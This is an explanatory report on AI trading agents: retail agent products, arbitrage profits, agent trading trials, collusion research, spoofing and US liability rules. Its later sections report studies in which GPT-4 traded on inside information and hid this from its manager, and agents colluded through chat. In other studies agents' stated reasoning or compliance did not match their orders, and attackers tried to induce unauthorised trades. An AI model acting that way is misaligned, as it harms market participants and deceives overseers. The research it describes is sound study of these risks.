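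The SEC proposed in 2023 to ban volume-based pricing for orders that brokers handle for customers. Exchanges could have kept volume-based pricing for members trading their own money, as long as they disclosed certain information and adopted rules against evasion, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025). High-frequency firms would therefore have kept their discounts. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said that any future attempt would require a new proposal.

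A separate SEC rule, adopted in 2024, would limit rebates indirectly by cutting the maximum fee for accepting a displayed offer from 30 cents per 100 shares to 10 cents for most stocks, leaving exchanges far less to pay out in rebates. Exchanges challenged the rule in court and lost in October 2025 (FindKnowDo, *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules*). The exchange MEMX (2026) then asked to keep the 30-cent limit for many stocks and to charge up to 15 cents for those that will trade in half-cent steps.

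In June 2026 the SEC postponed the lower cap until November 2027. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, also told staff to review the cap by the end of 2026, according to Mondo Visione (2026), so the SEC may change it before it takes effect. A smaller reform kept an earlier start date of February 2026, under an order in the Federal Register (2025). It requires exchanges to let traders know their fees and rebates at the time of each trade. Exchanges can still reward volume, but they have to set the rate using past trading, so a firm can no longer trade more at the end of a month to raise its rebate on trades it has already made.

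## How are AI agents faring in markets with human traders?

In tests published in 2026, most AI agents that chose their own trades lost money or earned less than an index fund. Traders have made millions of dollars from simple pricing errors on prediction markets, probably with the help of bots. No published study measures how much people lose to agents built on language models.

### What customers can use

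Robinhood, which has about 27 million funded customers, opened its platform to AI agents in May 2026, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). A customer connects an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude and puts money into a separate account for it. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can read the balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. At first it could trade only shares, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. Finder now also lists options and crypto, but not futures or event contracts, so these agents cannot yet bet on prediction markets through Robinhood.

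Robinhood (2026) reported that by late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, but the tools include price checks as well as orders. The announcement does not give the number of customers who let their agents trade without asking. It also introduced Robinhood Agents, a version built into the app for people who don't want to connect an outside AI.

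The broker Public began offering its own agents on 31 March 2026, according to Finder's *best agentic trading platforms*. The customer describes a task in plain English, and the AI turns it into conditions and actions. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* quotes the company's promise that an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do". On that description, many of Public's agents are fixed algorithms that an AI helped to write. But a guide by Public (2026) suggests giving an agent a broader goal and letting it work out the details, which is closer to an AI trading agent.

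The company Valory makes Polystrat, which its co-founder describes as an autonomous agent that trades on the prediction market Polymarket around the clock for its user (Chepkova, 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*).

| Product | What the agent may do | Limits | Who approves trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, with the customer's own agent | Trade shares, options and crypto | Only the money in a separate account | The customer, unless they have told the agent to trade without asking |
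| Robinhood Agents | Research, build strategies and trade | A separate account, and limits the customer sets | The customer by default, who can turn approval off |
| Public | Trade shares, options and bonds, and move cash | The conditions and amounts in the approved plan | The customer approves the whole plan once |
| Polystrat | Trade on Polymarket | Not given in its maker's description | Apparently nobody, once it is running |

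A separate account limits how much the customer can lose but does not improve the agent's decisions. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says the company does not supervise, monitor or audit outside agents.

Professional traders have been slower to hand over control, and many delegate less to an AI than a Robinhood customer can. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November 2026 that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it is consistent with a survey covered in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026), which found that nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production while giving it little autonomy.

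### Forty million dollars from prices that don't add up

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of large profits from mispricing on Polymarket. It studies arbitrage, which means buying and selling related contracts at prices that guarantee a profit. If Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 42 cents, someone who buys both pays 97 cents and is certain to collect $1.

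Another version occurs in markets with several possible winners. Suppose No contracts on three candidates cost 52, 68 and 74 cents, or $1.94 in all. Two of the three must lose, so the contracts will pay $2 whoever wins.

The researchers used public blockchain records of 86 million orders in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped each account's trades within windows of roughly half an hour to an hour, then checked whether the account had bought a full set of outcomes for less than the set would pay, or sold one for more.

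| Type of arbitrage | Profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No on the same question | $10.6 million |
| Several outcomes in the same market | $29.0 million |
| Two logically linked markets | About $0.1 million |

The total was about $39.6 million. The most profitable account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten made $8.2 million, or 21% of the total.

These profits carried some risk. A trader has to buy each contract separately and may fail to get the last one. The method also allows for traders who left out very unlikely outcomes and would have lost money if one had happened.

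The records also don't show which accounts are bots. Saguillo and colleagues describe some of the biggest accounts as "bot-like" because they traded so often. But two of the top ten made their profits in 200 and 211 transactions, few enough for a person to have made by hand. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may also use several wallets, as Polymarket calls its accounts, and that several people may share one.

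Whoever made these trades had little need for a language model, because a short program can add up prices and buy when the total is below $1. Linked markets are harder because the trader has to understand the questions. "Who will win the state?" and "By what margin?" must have consistent answers, but a trader can't see the connection from the prices alone. The researchers used a language model to search 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election. The model and an automatic check left 374 candidates. People read these and found only 13 suitable.

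The kind of arbitrage that would benefit most from a language model therefore earned the least, about 0.2% of the total. This could change, since the study used a small model from early 2025, and current models should find links between markets more reliably. The study also searched only pairs of markets with the same topic and closing date.

### Bot statistics without a source

The study behind the $40 million figure did not measure speed, and it could count trades up to an hour apart as one arbitrage. Chepkova nevertheless cites the figure as evidence that bots win by speed.

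Other figures have no visible source, and there seems to be no public dataset behind any of them. Chepkova reports that a "simple review" of Polymarket's leaderboard found 14 bots among the 20 most profitable wallets, but does not say who did the review or how they identified bots. The article attributes another claim, that only 7–8% of wallets consistently make money, to "some analyses". *The Last Human Trade* (2026), an article on Investing.com, puts the bots' share at 88–92% in short-term crypto markets and 30–40% in markets on national elections, but gives no source for either range.

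Such a dataset would be hard to build. Polymarket's public records show which wallet traded, but not whether a person, a fixed program or a language model made the decision. Researchers can guess whether a wallet is automated from how often and how regularly it trades, but this would not distinguish an AI agent from a fixed program. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of five-minute contracts, puts 99.57% of 243,155 wallets in a "retail/other" group. That group contains every wallet not classed as a market maker or suspected manipulator, so it presumably includes many small bots.

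Both articles also describe a bot that turned about $300 into more than $400,000 by trading crypto contracts before their prices caught up with the exchanges. People repeat the story because the result was exceptional, so even if it is true, it does not indicate what someone running a similar bot could expect.

### Tests with real and simulated money

Researchers who run the agents themselves don't have to identify them. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and later had them trade on Polymarket too. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems they built for crypto traders. In one, customers funded agents that traded memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no underlying business. In the other, agents mostly used simulated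 money to trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that have no expiry date.

Two other tests used shares. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) ran six models through several periods in a simulation designed to stop them from using knowledge of later events. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of one simulated account at a broker.

| Test | Money | Length | Number of agents | Result | Comparison |
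|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | Real | 57 days | 6, one account each | Losses of 16.0% to 30.8% | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polymarket | Real | About 4 weeks | The same 6 models | Average loss of 1.1% | None |
| Barton and colleagues, memecoins | Real | 21 days | 3,505, all on one model | 16.2% made a profit | None |
| Barton and colleagues, perpetual futures | Mostly simulated | One week of a longer trial | 117 | 15% made a profit | 53% of retail accounts |
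| *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, 2026 period | Simulated | Part of 2026 | 6 models, several runs | Average returns from −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% for an S&P 500 fund |
| Jia and colleagues | Simulated | 11 March to 28 August 2026 | 1 | Gain of 34.5% | 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund |

The last result is weaker evidence of AI success than it looks, because the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of live advice from language models. The account also fell further from its peak than the index fund did.

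The agents in the other share test trailed the index mainly because they kept so much cash. In 2026 they held an average of 57% of their money in shares. Putting 57% into the index fund would have earned about 6.9%, near the top of the agents' range. Holding cash helped them in the falling market of 2022, when all six models lost less than the index on average. But in the crash of early 2020, they held 69% in shares at the market's peak and only 14% at the bottom, so they had sold most of their shares before the recovery.

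In the memecoin market, the rules made it hard to win. Every purchase or sale cost 2.3%, and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token. Even so, customers together withdrew 92% of the crypto they had deposited.

The comparison with retail traders is more useful, but it isn't exact. The simulated accounts traded at the current market price however large the order was, and paid none of the regular charges for holding perpetual futures, so the agents' results look better than they should. The retail traders came from a leaderboard, which may have over-represented successful ones.

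An agent also has to turn a good forecast into a good trade. If it correctly puts an event's chance at 60% but pays 61 cents for the contract, it will lose money on average. *Beyond Forecasting (2026)* studies this step by keeping the forecasts fixed and changing only how the agent trades on them. The Kalshi test combined forecasting and trading, so its losses do not prove that the models forecast badly. In that test, the models that did more research did not earn more.

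### What a few weeks of trading can show

A short trial says little about an agent's skill, because luck has a large effect on returns. Suppose that an agent has no skill and that its account typically moves up or down by 20% over a year (one standard deviation). Over 57 days the typical move is about 8%, so roughly one such agent in six would finish more than 8% ahead. A real edge takes a long time to confirm:

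years needed ≈ (2 × yearly volatility / yearly edge)²

For an agent that truly beats the market by five percentage points a year, that is (2 × 20 / 5)², or 64 years.

All six accounts on Kalshi lost at least 16%, which makes luck alone a less convincing explanation. But the accounts traded in the same 29 series of markets at the same time, so one surprise could have hurt several of them. All six models have also since been superseded.

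Short trials are better at showing how agents behave, because each agent makes many decisions. In the futures test, the typical agent borrowed enough to hold a position worth five times the money behind it, in both calm and volatile markets. Forced closures of losing positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. Most of these came from agents whose owners had set them to follow price trends and trade as often as possible, although such agents held only about 11% of positions.

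The memecoin test also supports the worry that agents running on the same model will make the same mistake at the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The agents also shared instructions and market data, so the model may not have been the only cause.

A more expensive model might not have helped. When Barton and colleagues gave several leading models 416 situations from the futures test, they found no significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions. Owners' settings seem to have mattered more. Of the 87 memecoin customers who used only the on-screen controls and never chatted with their agent, 41% made a profit, though they may simply have been more careful people.

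### Agents that bargain for their owners

The choice of model seems to matter more when agents negotiate. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Everyone had the strongest model in the version of the market where people exchanged their goods. In parallel versions, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, and they got worse deals on average but did not seem to notice.

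This was a small experiment among colleagues, with little at stake. If the result holds more widely, complaints will be a poor guide to who is losing. A second-hand bicycle has no public price to check a deal against, but on a stock exchange an agent's owner can at least compare what the agent paid with the market price at that moment. That comparison would not show whether the trade was a good idea.

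Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in 2025, is a simulated market in which customers' agents look for businesses such as restaurants, and the businesses' agents make offers. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. On a stock exchange, speed is an advantage because the exchange handles orders one at a time. Here the advantage came from how the customers' agents chose, so changing how the market handles messages might not remove it. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether human customers would have chosen better.

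### Better prices, human losses and exit

Arbitrage makes prices consistent, but not necessarily accurate. If Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 42, traders who buy both will push the total towards $1. They don't need to know whether the event's true chance is 55% or 58%, and their trades don't reveal it. Inaccurate prices persist on Polymarket. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers trading since 2022, finds that contracts on unlikely events are too expensive and those on likely events too cheap, as in horse race betting. None of the tests above measured whether the agents' trades made prices more accurate.

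The evidence on human losses is also indirect. The same study describes retail customers as accepting offers from institutional market makers. In the bitcoin bets discussed earlier, retail accounts lost money while market makers gained. Neither study separates AI agents from other machines.

So far, the person most likely to lose money because of an AI agent may be its owner. The six models on Kalshi lost about $13,600 in total. Apart from fees, that money went to the traders on the other side, some of whom may have been people, so an unskilled agent can leave other participants better off.

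There is no sign yet that people are leaving prediction markets in large numbers, but nobody has measured it properly. NBA betting on Polymarket grew from $51 million in 2024 to $890 million in 2025, according to *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), but machines could account for much of that growth. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of wallets supply 79.2% of the money, so total volume is also a poor measure of ordinary users' activity.

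Brokers could provide better evidence. Robinhood keeps each agent's trades in a separate account, so it could compare them with the trades that similar customers make themselves. It could also check whether customers without agents start to lose more or trade less as more customers use agents.

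## Can AI agents learn to manipulate prices or collude?

In simulated markets, programs rewarded only for profit have learned to jointly hold back their trades and to mislead other traders. Language models without training for the task collude less reliably, and mostly when they set a seller's prices or can send each other messages. There seems to be no evidence yet of AI trading agents colluding in a real financial market.

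### Learning to punish a price cut

Companies that collude normally agree to keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that programs could keep prices high without an agreement. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error in which a program keeps a table estimating how much profit each action will bring in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

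The programs set prices for competing firms without communicating, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one firm cut its price, the other cut its own for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Tran and Yu (2026) ran Q-learning programs in the same pricing game in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. The rival's response was 1.3 times as large as the original cut, and the firm that cut its price first ended up worse off.

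### Two traders who know the true value

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a financial market. In each period, two Q-learning programs learn the true value of a new asset and decide how much of it to trade. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of these orders, but not who sent them. What the paper calls information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset and trade against price movements. These investors could be retail participants who trade on chart patterns, or institutions that plan to hold the asset until it pays out.

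Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than usual, and its price rises by $1 for every 2,400 shares the two programs buy in total.

| Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 each (competition) | 67 cents | $267 | $267 |
| 600 each (restraint) | 50 cents | $300 | $300 |
| 900 and 600 (A breaks ranks) | 62.5 cents | $337.50 | $225 |

Both programs earn more if they both trade less, but either could earn still more by trading more while the other holds back. When both hold back, the price is also less accurate, because it moves only half of the way to the true value instead of two-thirds.

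After each period, a program updates its estimate for the order it has just placed:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

In the main simulations, α is 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profit, is 0.95. Suppose the old estimate was $1,000, the order earned $80, and the best estimate for the next situation is also $1,000. The new estimate is then $1,000.30. Each result changes the estimate very little, so the program needs an enormous number of results.

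### Retaliation and a shared mistake

The programs learned to hold back in two different ways, depending on how much random trading there was.

When there was little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned to retaliate. Each program stored the last price and the last true value. If the price had moved unusually close to the true value, somebody had probably traded heavily, and both programs responded by trading heavily. Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to trade more for one period. It earned extra profit in that period, but in the next, both programs traded heavily and earned less than usual. When they removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit from collusion disappeared.

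The programs learned this strategy by trial and error, not by reasoning. Heavy trading looks profitable at first, while the rival is still trading at random. Once both trade heavily, profits fall, and each program lowers its estimate of what heavy trading earns. Eventually restraint looks better after a moderate price move, and each program's restraint then makes moderate moves more common.

When random trading is heavy, the programs can learn little from the price about what a rival did, and they keep their orders small because of a learning error. Suppose the order in the earlier example loses $10,000 because noise traders happened to buy at the same time. The program's profit estimate for that order falls from $1,000 to about $900. If a smaller order has an estimate of $950, the program switches to it and has little reason to try the larger one again. A lucky gain of $10,000 would raise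 the estimate to about $1,100, but the program would keep placing the order until ordinary results corrected the estimate. Bad luck therefore distorts estimates for longer than good luck does, especially for large orders, whose results vary the most.

In this case there is no retaliation for a regulator to find. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more, its rival did not react, and the program went back to its smaller orders even though the larger order had earned more. Limiting the programs' memory could prevent the first kind of collusion, but the researchers warn that it could make the learning error worse.

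### What other traders lose

Stronger collusion of either kind made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Who lost money to the programs depended on the amount of random trading.

| Average result per period, in the model's units | Two programs together | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little random trading | +108 | −108 | About 0 |
| Heavy random trading | +108 | −88 | −20 |
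| Extreme random trading | +109 | +16 | −125 |

In this model, the other investors lose money mainly because they have less information, so most of these losses would have occurred without collusion. In the first case, the programs earned about 10% more than they would have in competition, so the other investors would still have lost about 98 instead of 108.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. The objection matters for the law, but other traders lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues concede that the learning error might not count as collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition.

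### Could this happen outside a simulation?

The most serious practical objection is that training takes so long. Dou and colleagues' simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second during US stock exchange hours, the fastest would take more than three years and the slowest about 8,500. The pricing programs needed about a million rounds, which would take over a century at one price change an hour.

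Newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used neural networks, which apply what they learn about one price to similar prices instead of updating one entry in a table. In 36% of tests, the programs learned within about 50,000 rounds to punish price cuts enough to make them unprofitable. With hourly pricing, that many rounds would still take almost six years, in an unchanging market that no competitor enters or leaves.

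Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms already train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This solves the problem of time, but their programs learned by trading against each other, and real competitors would presumably train separately. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices and found that the models' behavior depended heavily on what they trained against. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed rule and ignored their rivals, while models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts. When two copies of this second kind of model competed, they kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, though cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Two firms that bought the same trained agent might therefore collude without either planning to.

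Another objection is that Q-learning is too simple to represent modern systems. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that some of the pricing results break down when researchers add noise, and that better learners might collude less. Tran and Yu reproduced the learning error in a trading simulation, then removed it with a method that also updates the estimates for orders the program did not place. Their result suggests that a well-designed program can avoid the error, although Dou and colleagues consider it a general feature of learning by trial and error. But more advanced methods do not always restore competition. In a simulation by Cont and Xiong, cited in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), market makers trained with neural networks settled on spreads above the competitive level.

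Competition from new traders is probably the best protection. If a third informed trader joins the restrained pair in the example and also buys 600 shares, the price rises by 75 cents and each of the three earns $150, the same as if they were all competing. One newcomer can therefore eliminate the benefit of restraint. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion generally weakened as the number of informed programs rose from two to nine, so their results are more worrying for a thinly traded asset that few firms understand than for the shares of a large company.

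The closest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Frick describes a study by Assad and colleagues in which stations' profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The rise took a couple of years. Petrol stations post public prices and face a few local rivals, so they can spot and punish a price cut much more easily than traders on a stock exchange can.

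### Language models that set prices or trade

Language models are already trained when deployed, so training time is not an obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or punishment.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability. In the other, they told it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher prices and brought profits close to those of a monopoly. An owner could therefore make collusion more likely with an instruction that seems harmless.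 The agents' notes sometimes mentioned a fear of price wars. When the researchers inserted a sentence expressing this fear into an agent's notes, its price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

High prices alone don't prove that agents are colluding, because agents that are bad at reaching a competitive price may set a higher one by mistake. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, where competition should produce six trades a round at about $2.00. Human traders came close to this in a 1962 experiment. Agents based on GPT-5.4 averaged only two to four trades a round, because they kept improving their offers by a cent instead of closing a deal. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, but by the last round its prices still varied about three times as much as the human traders' prices did.

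Tran and Yu's method can distinguish collusion from such mistakes. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to undercut its rival or trade more, and compare the rival's behavior in the two versions. Of nine pricing agents that had only written instructions, one, based on GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with GPT-5.2, so the two studies disagree about how often the model keeps prices high. Tran and Yu ran shorter sessions and used only one of the two sets of instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

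The language models colluded even less when they traded. Tran and Yu tested them in a simplified version of the market that Dou and colleagues used, and none punished a rival for trading more unless instructed to. Their profits were at or below the competitive level, so they had no gains from collusion to protect. This is the most relevant result for AI trading agents, though it covers one simple market and none of the agents had tools such as web search.

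Differences between agents also weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that pricing agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level when they were alike. This fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when some had better data. Adding more agents broke up the collusion, but combining a larger and a smaller model did not, because one led and the other followed.

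Communication seems to have the opposite effect. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested sellers in a market similar to a stock exchange. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, the sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. They also colluded more under pressure from an authority figure, and less under regulatory oversight. A post on the forum LessWrong, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although their only stated goal was profit. But agents do not always act on their messages. When Tran and Yu let small models exchange messages, most messages proposed acting together, yet no agent punished a rival for failing to cooperate.

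Stock exchanges do not give traders a chat channel, but agents could communicate elsewhere, such as through public posts. Reading what an agent writes is not a reliable way to detect collusion. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, far more often than it kept prices high. The survey also describes an experiment in which the most collusive model's written reasoning did not match how it reached its decisions.

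### Many agents with the same opinion

Agents can also move a price together without colluding, because errors that they share do not cancel out. If n agents each make errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r, the typical error in their average opinion is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Suppose 1,000 agents each misjudge a share's value by 10%. If their errors are independent, their average estimate is typically wrong by 0.3%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by 5.5%, and adding more agents barely reduces the error.

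Nobody has measured this correlation across the agents that people now use. The rush into one token in the memecoin test suggests such a correlation, but those agents shared data and instructions as well as a model. Laboratory results are mixed. The survey describes experiments at the Federal Reserve in which language models followed the crowd less than people did, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings in their instructions. These results suggest that agents may be more likely to trade alike because they read the same recommendation than because they watch each other.

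Agents that trade alike do not always cause a bubble, and they can steady a market if their shared estimate of an asset's value is right. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that language models used less varied strategies than people but kept prices closer to an asset's true value.

Newer models gave less reassuring results in Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), *Machine Spirits*. Six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and their forecasts determined the price:

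price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its true value is 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so an overoptimistic forecast nearly comes true. The researchers counted it as a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

Of 15 models, some kept the price near 60 and others produced bubbles like those in experiments with people. Markets that combined different models were unpredictable, since the same group could be stable in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next. Some of the most advanced models abandoned their own estimate of the value and followed the trend when others did, which could earn them more but made prices more volatile.

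Using a variety of models may therefore reduce collusion without preventing bubbles. Bubbles form more easily in Saxena and colleagues' market than in a real one, because forecasts feed directly into the price and nobody can bet against them. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the Bank of England set out plans in April 2026 to simulate AI agents herding under stress. The survey found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to agents' live trades.

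### Orders that a trader never wants filled

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares when the best buying price is $9.98. The trader places an order to buy 20,000 shares at $9.96. Others take this as a sign of strong demand and raise the best buying price to $10.03. The trader sells the 1,000 shares for $50 more than before and cancels the large order.

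Human traders manipulate prices too. In 2019 the CFTC fined Merrill Lynch Commodities $25 million for spoofing and manipulation over six years, according to *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024).

An agent rewarded only for profit could discover the tactic by accident. It might post a large buy order for an ordinary reason, happen to sell at a better price while the order stands, and then cancel it. A learning rule like the one above would then raise the estimated value of that sequence of actions. The agent would not need any concept of deception, which makes it awkward to apply laws that define spoofing by the trader's intention. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) uses this kind of learning to model what encourages traders to spoof.

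Opportunities to spoof seem to be common, at least in crypto markets. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a model on exchange data and estimated what a manipulator could have gained from each order over four days in December 2024. They found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. This does not mean that 31% were fake, or that an agent would have found the opportunities.

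The survey describes a clearer case of learned manipulation, although it involved posts instead of orders. In a simulation, a program that learned by trial and error controlled a language model that posted on a social media feed. Another program traded on the mood of the posts. The first program learned to manipulate the second, and this raised the first program's profit by about 50%. Real traders might learn to ignore a misleading account, but many real programs trade on news and social media, so the method could plausibly work outside the simulation.

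### Acting on a tip

A 2023 experiment is still the best-known test of whether a language model will break trading rules for profit. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes how researchers had GPT-4 trade for a firm, put it under pressure and gave it inside information. GPT-4 used the information in most runs and usually hid this from its manager. Even with the firmest warning against illegal trading, the rate of insider trading stayed slightly above zero.

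GPT-4 is long out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with the models that people now connect to their brokerage accounts. Newer models may be more honest, or better at recognising a test, so the old rate is weak evidence for either honesty or dishonesty in current agents.

More recent work shows that instructions alone are a weak safeguard. ReguSim, a simulation covered in the survey, recorded what agents said separately from the orders they tried to place. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not always place compliant orders. In another test, attackers tried 36 times to get an agent to make an unauthorised trade. An agent without safeguards accepted all 36 attempts, and one with the rules in its instructions accepted 20. A third design, in which separate software had to approve every trade, accepted none and still allowed all eight legitimate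 trades.

Approval software of this kind checks whether the agent has permission to trade, but not its reason for trading. An agent allowed to buy a company's shares could still buy them because of a leaked takeover plan, and the order would look normal. To detect that, a broker would need a record of what the agent read before placing the order.

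## Who is responsible for an AI agent's trades under present law?

In the United States, a customer who connects an AI agent to a brokerage account bears the agent's losses, and the broker must check and monitor the agent's orders. But if the agent manipulates a price without being asked to, possibly nobody has broken the law, because most US rules against manipulation require intent. The EU, the UK and India can penalise such a trade without proving intent. Like the US, they regulate financial firms much more closely than the developers of AI models.

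### One trade and four parties

Suppose a customer gives an agent 1,000 shares and $25,000 in cash, and tells it to sell the shares for as much as it can get. The agent spoofs the market, much like the trader in the previous section. It offers to buy 2,000 more shares at $9.96, a large order for a share that few people trade. The best buying price rises from $9.98 to $10.03, and the agent sells the 1,000 shares and cancels its offer. The customer makes an extra $50 at the buyers' expense.

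According to LexBlog, Robinhood's terms treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and make the customer assume all the risk. Such terms can determine whether the customer or the broker bears a loss, but not whether the customer manipulated the market. That depends on what the customer knew and wanted, and the customer may have wanted only a good price.

The developer's duties depend on whether the law classes it as a broker or an investment adviser. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that a broker's business is carrying out securities transactions for others, while an adviser's is giving advice on securities for compensation. Advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. A company that sells a trading agent might fit either definition. The fit is less clear for a company whose general-purpose chatbot a customer has connected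 to a broker. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment advice need not register as advisers. The developer of an agent that has read a customer's holdings would have trouble using that exemption.

The broker must act in the customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. This duty covers recommendations from an agent that the broker supplies, but probably not an outside agent's choices, because the broker didn't recommend them. Either way, the broker must check the orders. The agent's offer would cost $19,920, which the customer can afford, so it would pass the pre-trade checks. Brokers must also look for signs of manipulation in their customers' trading, such as a large offer that is withdrawn right after a sale. One case would be weak evidence of manipulation, but a broker would find it hard to dismiss 50.

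The exchange has to enforce its rules against its members, which are brokers and trading firms rather than retail customers. It can question the broker and refer the case to the SEC, but its records are unlikely to show which AI model chose the trade.

### FINRA's position

FINRA, which supervises US brokers, says its rules are meant to be "technology neutral" and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. A broker therefore needs as good a basis for an AI's recommendation as for an employee's. According to the law firm Debevoise, blaming generative AI is not a defence.

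The same rule can be harder to meet when a broker uses AI. The broker must be able to show that a recommendation suited the customer, given its cost and the reasonably available alternatives. An employee can explain why they made a recommendation, but a language model may be unable to identify which information it relied on.

Ruppert, a FINRA executive, lists seven risks:

- An agent may act without a person's approval.
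- It may exceed the authority that the user gave it or meant to give it.
- Its reasoning may take so many steps that nobody can trace the result.
- It may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data.
- A general-purpose agent may not know enough about the industry.
- A badly designed reward may lead it to harm investors, firms or markets.
- It may have the usual faults of generative AI, such as bias and made-up facts.

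The trade above shows the risk of a badly designed reward. The agent's goal was legitimate but did not account for the harm to the buyers.

FINRA encourages firms to monitor what their agents can access, decide where a person must review their work, record their actions and set limits on their behaviour, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). These are suggestions, and Ruppert's article states that it creates no new requirements. FINRA raised AI agents again in its report for 2027 (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026). The guidance mainly covers agents that brokers use themselves. FINRA has no authority over a developer that is not a member, or over a customer who brings an agent from elsewhere.

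### Why intent is hard to prove

Under US futures law, a cancelled order counts as spoofing only if the trader placed it intending to cancel it before it could trade. For shares, the SEC relies mostly on general bans on manipulation and fraud. Most of these require scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness.

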